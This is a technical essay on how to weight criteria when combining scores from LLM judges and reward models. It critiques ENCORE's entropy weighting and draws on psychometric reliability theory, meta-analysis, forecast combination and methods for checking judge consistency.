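High entropy means varied scores in ENCORE but similar scores in the entropy weight method, so it is easy to get the direction wrong. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) write in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that the classical entropy method gives lower weights to attributes with greater variability, but it gives them higher weights. This error could have serious consequences because they want to weight ethical criteria automatically when a military system is tested in many simulated situations.

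Their own method computes the variance of a criterion's scores across situations for each course of action, converts these variances into shares and calculates the entropy of these shares. They state that a criterion should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for all courses of action. But they make the weight proportional to the entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal.

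The error changes the result of the paper's example, which compares two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. Force protection, which stands for military advantage, has variances of 7.0 and 2.5 in the two scenarios. Proportionality, which stands for ethical acceptability, has variances of 1.0 and 4.0. Proportionality's variances differ more in relative terms, so by the stated reasoning it should get more weight. Instead, it gets 0.46 and force protection gets 0.54, and the first scenario ranks higher, 9.94 to 8.92. The classical method, which uses 1 minus the normalized entropy, gives proportionality 0.62 and force protection 0.38. The second scenario then ranks higher, 9.25 to 8.15.

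*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which rates language models for financial work on seven dimensions, lists entropy weighting as one way to adapt its weights to a particular use. It describes each dimension's weight as proportional to its entropy but doesn't specify which entropy. For the four rules here, weights proportional to share entropy would give the constant rule A the most weight (0.28), while weights proportional to rating entropy would give it none. The ambiguity doesn't affect the main results of *CM-LRS*, which use equal weights.

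### Could ENCORE work by evening out the rules' influence?

A rule's influence on the ranking depends on its weight times its spread. Multiplying the weights in the example by the standard deviations, and rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives the influence of each rule:

| Rule | Equal weights | Entropy weight method | ENCORE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
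| B | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

With equal weights, rule B has 1.7 times the influence of rule D. ENCORE reduces this to 1.4, because B has both higher rating entropy and a wider spread than D. Here ENCORE acts like standardization, which gives every rule's scores the same spread. But rule C has the highest entropy and less spread than B, so ENCORE increases B's influence from 1.7 times that of C to 3.9 times.

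ENCORE therefore evens out the influence of real safety rules only if their entropy rises with their spread. This happens when the judge rates in small, regular steps and the rules' ratings follow distributions of the same shape. Doubling a rule's spread then roughly doubles the number of different ratings in use, so ENCORE divides the rule's weight by $\sqrt{2}$, and its influence grows by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. At a temperature of 1, the weight would halve and the influence would stay the same, as with full standardization.

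Entropy and spread also tend to rise together when most responses get the top rating and the rules differ mainly in how many responses fail. Safety data plausibly fit this pattern, especially if the judge mostly uses 0, 0.5 and 1, as Li and colleagues found in their earlier work.

Standardization could explain ENCORE's gains on RewardBench, but not the correlation between entropy and accuracy. Li and colleagues measured each rule's accuracy separately, and multiplying all of a rule's ratings by a positive constant doesn't change which of two responses gets the higher rating. So high-entropy rules may really be less accurate in their data, even if the improvement in the combined score comes mostly from reducing the influence of widely spread rules.

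The way the network learns makes this more likely. Li and colleagues train its heads by regression with a squared error, so the best prediction for a response is the average rating of responses of that kind. If the judge's ratings on a rule were pure guesses, the head could not predict them and would output roughly the same number for every response. The rule would then have little influence even with a high weight, so lowering the weight would gain little. If a head produces widely spread scores, the ratings on its rule must contain some pattern that the network can learn, though that pattern may be a consistent mistake by the judge.

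Li and colleagues could test the hypothesis without training another network by scoring the same 740 RewardBench pairs with the existing heads in three ways: ENCORE's weights on the original scores, equal weights on standardized scores, and ENCORE's weights on standardized scores. The standard deviations should come from the heads' outputs, since these can be much less spread out than the judge's ratings. If equal weights on standardized scores did as well as ENCORE, the entropy calculation would be unnecessary. If ENCORE's weights on standardized scores did better than equal weights, that would be evidence that low-entropy rules deserve more influence.

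The published results leave out this comparison, but the conference version includes a baseline that uses one randomly chosen rule at a time. Its safety score averages 76.4 over three draws, against 85.5 for equal weights on all ten rules. Li and colleagues report only the average for this baseline. Spread cannot affect the ranking from a single rule, so separate results for each of the ten rules would show whether low-entropy rules also do better on this benchmark.

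Standardizing the safety heads could help or hurt, because the closest published evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues made judge models more accurate with whitened weights, but these weights also correct for overlapping criteria, so the gain can't be credited to standardization alone. They recommend whitened weights for open-ended tasks in which many criteria each carry part of the evidence, and otherwise use weights proposed by a language model. When Fan and colleagues equalized the score gaps of their criteria, the rankings got worse.

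## When greater spread should raise or lower a weight

A criterion's scores can be widely spread because the options really differ or because the scoring is unreliable. Both increase the standard deviation and usually the entropy, but real differences tend to make a criterion more useful, while scoring errors make it less useful. The right weight also depends on whether the criteria all measure one quality or measure separate qualities that each matter.

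### Three sources of spread

Suppose two judges each rate the same fifty responses several times on a privacy rule. The ratings can differ because some responses protect privacy better than others. They can also differ because a judge gives the same response 0.6 one time and 0.8 another, or because the judges consistently disagree, for example about whether naming someone's employer is a violation.

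In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored responses to 29 questions, 50 times each. About 55% of the variance was between questions and 45% between repeated ratings. The paper treats all of the variance between questions as genuine differences in quality, but some of it could be error, because a judge that makes the same mistake about a response every time adds to that variance.

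Scores can vary more between judges than between one judge's repeated ratings. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had a judge rate the same samples ten times, and the ratings of a sample had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. Across three different judges, the average was 0.10 to 0.22. Part of the disagreement between judges is a difference in strictness. On one metric, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. If every judge rates every response, disagreement about which responses are better changes the ranking, but strictness that a judge applies equally to all of them doesn't.

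Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, divides the variance of ratings among such sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to simulated ratings by three models of 120 written requests. Differences between the requests account for 67.5% of the variance, and variation between repeated ratings accounts for 6.7%. Another 9.5% comes from the models' disagreement about which requests are better, and 4.8% from their differences in strictness. The rest comes from the wording of the models' instructions.

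ENCORE uses only one judge, so its rating entropy combines real differences with that judge's inconsistency and does not reflect disagreement between judges.

Which of these sources is noise depends on the purpose, since "what is signal to some is noise to others" (Revelle and Condon, 2014, *Reliability*). A developer who wants the average opinion of all raters can treat their disagreement as noise, but it is signal for a developer who wants to know whether a response offends some group of users.

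### When all the criteria measure one quality

Suppose a developer scores responses on several criteria only to estimate one hidden quality $q$, such as overall safety. The score on criterion $j$ is

$$s_j = \lambda_j q + \varepsilon_j$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is how many points the score rises when $q$ rises by one. The error $\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero and variance $\nu_j$, and the errors on different criteria are independent. If we scale $q$ to have variance 1, the observed variance of the scores is $\lambda_j^2 + \nu_j$, the sum of signal and noise.

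The weighted total is then

$$\sum_j w_j s_j = \Big(\sum_j w_j \lambda_j\Big) q + \sum_j w_j \varepsilon_j$$

and the ratio of its signal variance to its noise variance is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2 \nu_j}$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this ratio cannot exceed $\sum_j \lambda_j^2/\nu_j$, and it reaches that limit when

$$w_j \propto \frac{\lambda_j}{\nu_j}$$

So a criterion should get more weight if it responds strongly to the hidden quality and less if its scores contain a lot of error. *A Cautionary Note on the Finite Sample Behavior of Maximal Reliability* (Aguirre-Urreta, Rönkkö and McIntosh, 2019) gives the same formula for psychological tests.

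Here are two scenarios with two criteria each:

| Scenario | Loadings | Noise variances | Observed variances | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 5 | 1 : 2 |
| Equal loadings | 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 4 : 1 |

An analyst who sees only the variances, 2 and 5, cannot tell which scenario applies. If the criteria have equal noise, the extra variance is all signal, and the criterion with variance 5 should get twice the other's weight. If they have equal loadings, the extra variance is all noise, and that criterion should get a quarter of the other's weight.

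Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, provides a formula that shows how much the wrong weights cost. If the scores follow normal distributions and the total has reliability $R$, meaning that a share $R$ of its variance is signal, the probability that it ranks two randomly chosen responses correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{R}$$

For the two scenarios this gives:

| Weights | Equal noise | Equal loadings |
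|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 87% | 70% |
| 1 : 1 | 86% | 73% |
| 4 : 1 | 81% | 77% |

Adjusting the weights in the wrong direction gives results 6 or 7 percentage points worse than the best weights. Equal weights are 1 point worse than the best in one scenario and about 4 in the other, so they are a fairly safe choice for someone who doesn't know where the spread comes from.

The correlation between the two criteria is not enough to determine whether greater spread should raise or lower a weight, even though it is 0.63 in the equal-noise scenario and 0.32 in the other. With loadings of 1.25 and 1.6 and noise variances of 0.4375 and 2.44, the observed variances are still 2 and 5 and the correlation is still 0.63, but the best weights are about 4.4 to 1 instead of 1 to 2. The analyst needs more criteria that measure the same quality, or direct evidence about the noise, such as repeated ratings.

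### When spread alone is enough

Observed spread does determine the best weights if the analyst knows that the criteria are alike in some other respect:

| What the criteria have in common | Best weight | Effect of more spread |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | Proportional to $\lambda_j$ | More weight |
| Loading | Proportional to $1/\nu_j$ | Less weight |
| Reliability | Proportional to $1/s_j$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation | Less weight, so that influence stays equal |

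If the criteria have equal noise, the usual MCDA rule of raising the nominal weight of a widely spread criterion is correct. This counts the spread twice, but the extra weight is justified because the criterion also has a better ratio of signal to noise. If the loadings are equal, a widely spread criterion should get a lower weight instead. If the criteria are equally reliable, it is best to standardize the scores and then weight them equally. Equal weights on the original scores are best if the loadings are proportional to the noise variances, a condition that follows from Baker's comparison of weighted and unweighted totals.

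CRITIC, which lowers a criterion's weight when it correlates with the others, can favor unreliable criteria if all of them measure one quality. Mosier (1943), in *On the reliability of a weighted composite*, showed that the most reliable total gives more weight to components that correlate with the rest and less to those with a large error variance. Suppose three criteria have the same spread, and signal makes up 80% of the variance in the first two and 20% in the third. The weights that make the total most reliable are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. CRITIC instead gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, with the most weight on the least reliable criterion, because its errors lower its correlation with the others.

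Research on choosing benchmarks for language models supports the idea that signal and noise have to be considered together. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used existing models trained on 25 collections of text to test whether a benchmark ranked the collections in the same order for small models as for larger ones. It measured signal by the widest gap between the models' scores and noise by how much a model's score fluctuated near the end of training, both relative to the average score. Neither one alone correlated much with how often the two rankings agreed, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79.

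### Inverse-variance weighting

Medical researchers use the equal-loadings rule when they combine trials of the same treatment in a meta-analysis. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, explains in its handbook that more precise results get more weight. If two trials estimate the same effect with error variances of 1 and 4, inverse-variance weighting weights them 4 to 1.

The formula $\lambda_j/\nu_j$ applies inverse-variance weighting to scores on different scales. Dividing a score by its loading $\lambda_j$ gives $q + \varepsilon_j/\lambda_j$, which estimates $q$ directly with error variance $\nu_j/\lambda_j^2$. The rescaled score therefore gets a weight of $\lambda_j^2/\nu_j$, which is equivalent to weighting the original score by $\lambda_j/\nu_j$.

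A trial's error variance measures how much its result would vary if researchers repeated the trial. For a safety rule, the counterpart is the variance of repeated ratings of the same response. ENCORE also gives less weight to scattered ratings, but it measures the scatter across different responses.

Meta-analysis also has a way of dealing with real differences between trials, for example because the patients differ. *Meta-Analysis Methods for Evidence Synthesis* describes the random-effects weights

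$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the error variance of trial $i$ and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between trials. With error variances of 1 and 4 and a $\tau^2$ of 5, the weights are 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Even a very precise trial measures the effect only for its own kind of patient, so precision counts for less when the true effects vary.

Forecasters face a similar problem when they average several predictions of one outcome. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 to choose the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. For two forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and an error correlation of $\rho$, the weight of forecast 1 is

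$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and forecast 2 gets the remainder. With error variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same ratio of 4 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5 they are 1 and 0, and at 0.8 they are 1.33 and −0.33. The worse forecast gets a negative weight because it contains a magnified version of the better one's error, so subtracting some of it cancels part of that error.

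Forecasters can measure these errors once they learn the true outcome, whereas nobody observes the true safety of a response. Even with measured errors, equal weights are hard to beat in forecasting. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that weights estimated from a limited record are uncertain, which adds to the variance of the combined forecast. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) describes a version of Bates and Granger's approach that ignores the correlations between errors. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but the weights will be wrong if the forecasts tend to fail together.

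Test developers have the same difficulty. Aguirre-Urreta and colleagues show that weights estimated from a small sample, such as fewer than 100 people, produce a less reliable total than the best possible weights would. The usual formula also overstates that total's reliability, so the developer may not notice the loss.

### Item discrimination

In test theory, a question discriminates well if people with more of the measured ability are much more likely to answer it correctly. A common model for the probability of passing item $j$ is

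$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(q - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$, the slope, is its discrimination. If the model holds, the best weight for the item is $a_j$.

MCDA authors also want criteria to discriminate, but by this they mean that the options should get different scores. A yes-or-no rule that half of the responses pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible, whether its verdicts track safety perfectly or come from coin tosses. Discrimination with respect to $q$ is very high for the perfect verdicts and zero for the coin tosses. To estimate it, the analyst has to compare the verdicts with other evidence about $q$, such as the verdicts on the other rules.

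Weighting by discrimination doesn't always help much. *The Support for Economic Inequality Scale* compared weighting questionnaire items by their discrimination slopes with weighting them equally. The two totals measured the underlying attitude with almost the same precision, so the scale's developers recommended equal weights because they are simpler.

Baker raises a different objection to reliability-based weights for examinations. If the examiners have told students that every question carries the same maximum mark, giving some questions more weight afterwards would be unfair, even if it made the total more reliable.

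### When each criterion matters separately

A developer may care about privacy and non-violence as separate goals rather than as two signs of general safety. Let $t_j$ be a response's true score on criterion $j$ and $v_j$ the value of one point on that criterion, which someone has to decide separately. The developer wants to rank the responses by $\sum_j v_j t_j$ but sees only the noisy scores $s_j = t_j + \varepsilon_j$.

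The best estimate depends on how far to trust each score. Measure $t_j$ and $s_j$ as deviations from their averages, and choose the factor $b$ that minimizes the average of $(t_j - b s_j)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t_j, s_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_j)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(t_j) + \nu_j}$$

This is the criterion's reliability. If both the true scores and the errors are uncorrelated across criteria, each criterion's weight should be $v_j$ times its reliability.

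The factor is 0.8 if the true scores have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, and 0.2 if the two variances are swapped. The observed variance is 5 in both cases, so spread alone again cannot determine the weight.

Suppose the developer values the two rules equally. Response A is 3 points above average on the reliable rule and average on the noisy one. Response B is average on the reliable rule and 4 points above average on the noisy one. B has the higher total, 4 to 3, but A has the higher estimated true total, 2.4 to 0.8.

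With the noise variance fixed at 1, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 as the true variance rises from 1 to 4 to 9. With the true variance fixed at 4, the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 to 16. The factor never exceeds 1, so the weight never exceeds $v_j$, however wide the true spread. If the scores contain no errors, the weight is $v_j$.

Test theorists call this adjustment Kelley's regressed score. In Revelle and Condon's example, trainee pilots take a test with an average score of 50 and a reliability of 0.5. For a pilot who scores 70, the best estimate of the true score is 60.

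Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that these estimates are biased, tending to be too low for people with high true scores and too high for people with low ones. They also depend on the comparison group, so one person can have a different estimate for each group they belong to. On a single test, pulling everyone towards the same average doesn't change the ranking, but pulling men and women towards separate averages usually does. The same could happen if a developer pulled responses to medical and legal questions towards separate averages and then ranked them together.

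### Rules that overlap partly

Real safety rules probably lie between these two cases. A response that violates one rule may be more likely to violate another, but the rules are not all measurements of the same thing. If $T$ is the covariance matrix of the true scores, $N$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $v$ is the list of values, the best weights are

$$w = (T + N)^{-1}\, T\, v$$

This formula includes both cases. Suppose two rules have true variances of 1 and noise variances of 1 and 4. This table gives the weight of the more reliable rule divided by the weight of the noisier one:

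| Correlation between true scores | Equal value | Noisier rule matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When the developer values the noisier rule three times as much as the other, that rule gets the larger weight if the true scores are uncorrelated. If the true scores are perfectly correlated, both rules measure the same thing, so how much the developer values each one doesn't affect the weights. The developer should then rely mainly on the less noisy rule. Treating separate rules as measures of one quality can therefore remove the developer's priorities from the weights.

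### Which rule fits which task

The MCDA rule makes most sense for accurately measured attributes of a fixed list of options. If an energy planner knows the cost and land requirement of four power sources, nearly all of the spread reflects real differences between them, so the planner has no reason to give a criterion less weight because its scores vary.

Max-min scaling gives one valid reason to put more weight on a criterion with a wide spread, though wide spread does not automatically justify more weight. In the Indian energy table, installed cost runs from 596 to 1,817 dollars per kilowatt, so moving from 0 to 1 on the scaled column saves 1,221 dollars per kilowatt. If the most expensive source cost only 1,003 dollars, the same step would save 407. A planner who values every dollar equally should then give the scaled column a third of its previous weight relative to the other criteria.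 This correction restores a difference that the scaling removed, but the planner still has to decide what a dollar is worth compared with a square metre of land. The planner cannot get the correction from the standard deviation of the scaled column, because every scaled column has the same range.

ENCORE's weighting rule makes most sense if noisy judges all measure one quality, their scores have similar loadings, and extra scatter comes mainly from errors. Li and colleagues judge each of the ten scoring rules by how well it predicts which response people prefer, which in effect treats all ten as signs of one overall preference. If the loadings are similar and the noise differs, the more scattered rules will be less accurate, which is what they found.

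That test is less suitable if the developer wants each rule followed for its own sake. Privacy may rarely decide which of two responses people prefer, so a privacy rule could predict preferences poorly even if the judge rates privacy perfectly. That low accuracy would not be a reason to reduce the rule's weight. If the ratings are noisy, the developer should multiply the rule's value by its reliability or collect better ratings. For example, averaging 16 independent ratings of each response would raise reliability from 0.2 to 0.8.

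### Errors that the judges share

All of these weights can fail if the errors are correlated. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that independent errors partly cancel when a reward combines many criteria. With $M$ equally weighted criteria and a noise variance of $\nu$ on each, the noise variance of the average is $\nu/M$. They warn that correlated errors don't cancel in this way. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $c$, the noise variance is

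$$\frac{\nu\,[1 + (M-1)c]}{M}$$

With ten rules and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.55\nu$ instead of $0.1\nu$, and adding more rules cannot bring it below $0.5\nu$. The shared errors also make the criteria correlate with one another, so an analyst who assumes independent errors will overestimate the loadings.

Using different judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Established methods of reweighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy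 lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

### Mistakes that look like signal

A biased judge can be perfectly consistent. If it flags every response containing the word "kill", including instructions for stopping a computer program, its repeated ratings of the same response will agree. The false alarms also add to the spread between responses, so weighting by either standard deviation or apparent reliability would favour its scores. Cochrane makes the same distinction between bias and imprecision, because repeating a biased study gives the wrong answer on average, however precise each result is.

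Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings. The language models gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This raised the variance that the analysis counted as signal to 1.09, compared with 0.87 for the human raters. The problem was not visible in the reliability figures, only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with text length.

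### Disagreement about values

Half the raters might give a sarcastic joke 0.2 for respectfulness and the other half 0.8, and everyone might give the same rating again the next day. The average of 0.5 matches nobody's opinion, and adding raters would not reveal a score they all agree on. Lowering a rule's weight because its ratings vary would reduce the influence of the rules on which people's values differ.

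People can disagree systematically even on questions that seem factual. Kohli cites evidence that this is partly why they differ on whether one sentence follows from another. A developer has to decide whose judgements should count, or how to combine them, before any formula can treat the remaining variation as error.

### Selected options

Reliability depends on the responses as well as the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that gave the wrong verdict on 4.7% of checklist items. A standard reliability coefficient for this judge ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

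Suppose a rule's scores have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, and a developer removes the worst responses, which reduces the true variance to 0.5. The rule's reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.33, even though the judge is just as accurate. If the rule matters in its own right, its weight should fall by the same proportion when ranking the remaining responses, but that weight would be too low for new responses that include serious violations. If all the criteria instead measure a single quality $q$, narrowing its range makes the total less reliable but doesn't change the best weights, because the loadings and noise variances stay the same.

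Choosing responses by their scores causes another problem, since the highest scores tend to include errors that raised them. Revelle and Condon illustrate this with baseball. A player who bats .343 in a league with an average of .260 would be expected to bat about .291 the next year, because the year-to-year reliability of batting averages is only 0.38. Responses chosen for high safety scores will likewise be less safe on average than their scores indicate.

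*Further Optimization of the Reliability of the 28-Joint Disease Activity Score* shows how much the best weights can differ between groups. The score measures the severity of rheumatoid arthritis, and one of its components is a blood test for inflammation. The weight for this test that maximized reliability was 0.650 among 466 patients who responded quickly to treatment and 0.052 among 80 who responded slowly. Using the quick responders' weight for the slow responders would give the test more than twelve times the weight that was most reliable for them, though some of the difference may come from the small size of the slow group.

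## Measuring how reliable each criterion's scores are

To weight a criterion by its reliability, a developer has to know how much of the spread in its scores is error. One round of ratings from one judge isn't enough to measure this. In an example from Zhu, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for a judge's verdicts, but it would also have been 0.52 for a judge that made no errors.

The developer therefore needs more ratings or some labels. There are four main checks, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

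| Check | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the same responses again | Random variation in one judge's ratings | Mistakes the judge repeats every time |
| Reword the question | Dependence on the phrasing | Mistakes the judge makes under every wording |
| Compare judges | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Mistakes the judges share |
| Compare with labelled responses | Shared mistakes | Mistakes in the labels, and biases that leave overall agreement high |

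*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise tests a judge's consistency and compares the judge with people only if it passes. The paper treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable.

### Rating the same responses again

Suppose a judge rates four responses on a privacy rule three times each:

| Response | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |
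| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 |

Within each row, the squared distances from the average add up to 0.02. Dividing by one less than the number of ratings gives a noise variance of 0.01. The same calculation for the four averages gives 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Some of that is still noise, because an average of three ratings keeps a third of the noise variance, 0.0033. The remaining 0.0133 is the estimated signal. The reliability of a single rating is then

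$$\frac{0.0133}{0.0133 + 0.01} = 0.57$$

and the reliability of the average of three is 0.0133/0.0167, or 0.80. A usable estimate needs far more than four responses, and the developer has to repeat the exercise for every rule. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that two judges repeated their ratings of summaries closely for coherence and consistency but very poorly for fluency. Extra ratings also bring less and less. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the gain from further repeats was small after about twenty.

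A high figure from this check proves little, because developers often run judges at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time, so the ratings barely vary. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 92.3% and 0.340. The human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' low correlations. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Both models are old and small, and a current judge would probably do better, but a developer couldn't confirm that from repeated ratings alone.

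### Rewording the question

Averaging repeated ratings reduces random noise but does not remove the effect of choices such as how the question is worded or which judge is used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this distinction to every stage of an evaluation. The developer can find the effect of wording by asking the same question in different words and comparing the answers.

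A judge may change its answer even when the wording stays the same, so measuring the effect of rewording requires a baseline. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges each item under two wordings and also repeated the original wording, then compared how often each judge's answers agreed in the two cases. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with only two possible answers. Llama3-8B repeated all its coherence ratings when the wording stayed the same, but only 67% of them when it changed. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, but coherence still had the largest drop when the paper reduced the ratings to two categories.

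*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its safety verdicts even when the policy stayed the same. It changed 7% to 9% after a rewrite of the policy, so the rewrites accounted for only about 1 point. Without that baseline, the raw figures would have made it look like the least stable judge. For another judge, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond its own baseline.

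A judge that ignores the rule would pass this test, because its verdict would be the same under any wording. A developer can catch that by reversing the rule's meaning, which should reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on medical conversations, and the verdict reversed for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. Some failures may come from faulty reversals, since another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rules, but the researchers checked a sample by hand and the rates of reversed verdicts are very low.

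### Comparing judges

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used two judges to score how misaligned a model's answers were. One judge gave 94% of the answers the same score across three runs, with a reliability of 0.977. Agreement between the two judges was only 0.627, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Kishore shows how to combine the first three checks. In the simulated ratings of written requests, real differences between requests had a variance of 1.089. If a developer averages ratings over $q$ wordings, $m$ judges and $r$ repeats, the noise variance that affects the ranking is

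$$\frac{0.052}{q} + \frac{0.154}{m} + \frac{0.072}{qm} + \frac{0.108}{qmr}$$

The four terms come from wordings that change the order of the requests, judges that do so, particular combinations of the two, and variation between repeats. Repeats shrink only the last term:

| Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Ratings per request | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
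| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Repeating the ratings alone would have given a reliability of about 0.93 for the first row, because it counts everything that stays constant between repeats as signal. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on different wordings and judges before repeats, at least if real judges behave like the simulated ones.

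Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and in about half of those errors they saw a contradiction where most people saw none. On another dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%, but comparing the judges with each other could not have shown which one to trust.

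### Checking against labelled responses

To find shared mistakes, the developer needs responses with trusted labels. The labels should be about the rule itself, not about which response people prefer overall.

In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores unfinished attempts to repair software on several criteria. Tests later show whether each attempt succeeded, which provides unusually good labels. Searching for the weights that agreed best with the test results, without changing the criteria, raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs. Safety rules rarely have such a test, so people have to supply the labels.

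If a judge agrees with 160 of 200 labels, its accuracy is 80%, give or take about 5.5 points. Two hundred labels per rule are therefore enough to identify a very bad judge, but too few to reliably rank rules whose accuracies differ by a few points.

High agreement can also hide a bias. Kishore's combined model ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual agreement checks, despite a built-in bias toward longer texts. The developer therefore has to check whether the judge's errors vary with features that might bias its scores, such as length.

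### Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the rewording check to set weights. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), applies to criteria that a response either meets or fails. URW computes a separate weight for each criterion on each response, whereas ENCORE gives each rule a single weight based on the spread of its scores across responses.

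The judge answers each question under six wordings at a temperature of zero. The share of "met" answers is the vote share, and the majority gives the verdict. URW then compares the vote with about 2,000 earlier verdicts for which the correct answer is known. For each labelled case $i$, let $s_i$ be the distance between the vote share and the correct answer, which is 0 or 1. For the new case, let $s$ be the distance between the vote share and the majority verdict. The weight, before rescaling, is

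$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \text{number of labelled cases with } s_i \ge s}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled cases. This is a conformal p-value, a measure of how ordinary the new case would look among the labelled ones if the verdict were correct.

Suppose the judge was unanimous and correct in 1,600 of 1,999 labelled cases. A new unanimous verdict has $s = 0$, so every labelled case counts and the weight is 1. A five-to-one vote has $s = 1/6$. Only the other 399 cases are at least that far from the correct answer, so the weight falls to 400/2,000, or 0.20. It would fall even further for a judge that was unanimous and correct more often.

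Pan and colleagues prove that, for any level $\alpha$, the probability that a verdict is correct and gets a weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones closely enough that they could all have come in any order. A correct verdict's distance is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it is seldom among the most extreme. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training can break this assumption because it changes the model's responses.

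The theorem doesn't guarantee a low weight for a wrong verdict. If the judge makes the same mistake under all six wordings, the mistake gets full weight. The guarantee is also only an average over all criteria. If privacy accounts for 3% of the verdicts, every correct privacy verdict could have a weight of 0.05 without contradicting the theorem.

The table shows how often three judges chose the response that people preferred, in percent, first with equal weights and then with URW:

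| Benchmark | Pairs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 1,147 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 79.1 → 81.9 | 80.3 → 81.8 |
| ResearchQA | 169 | 63.3 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 69.2 | 63.0 → 68.0 |
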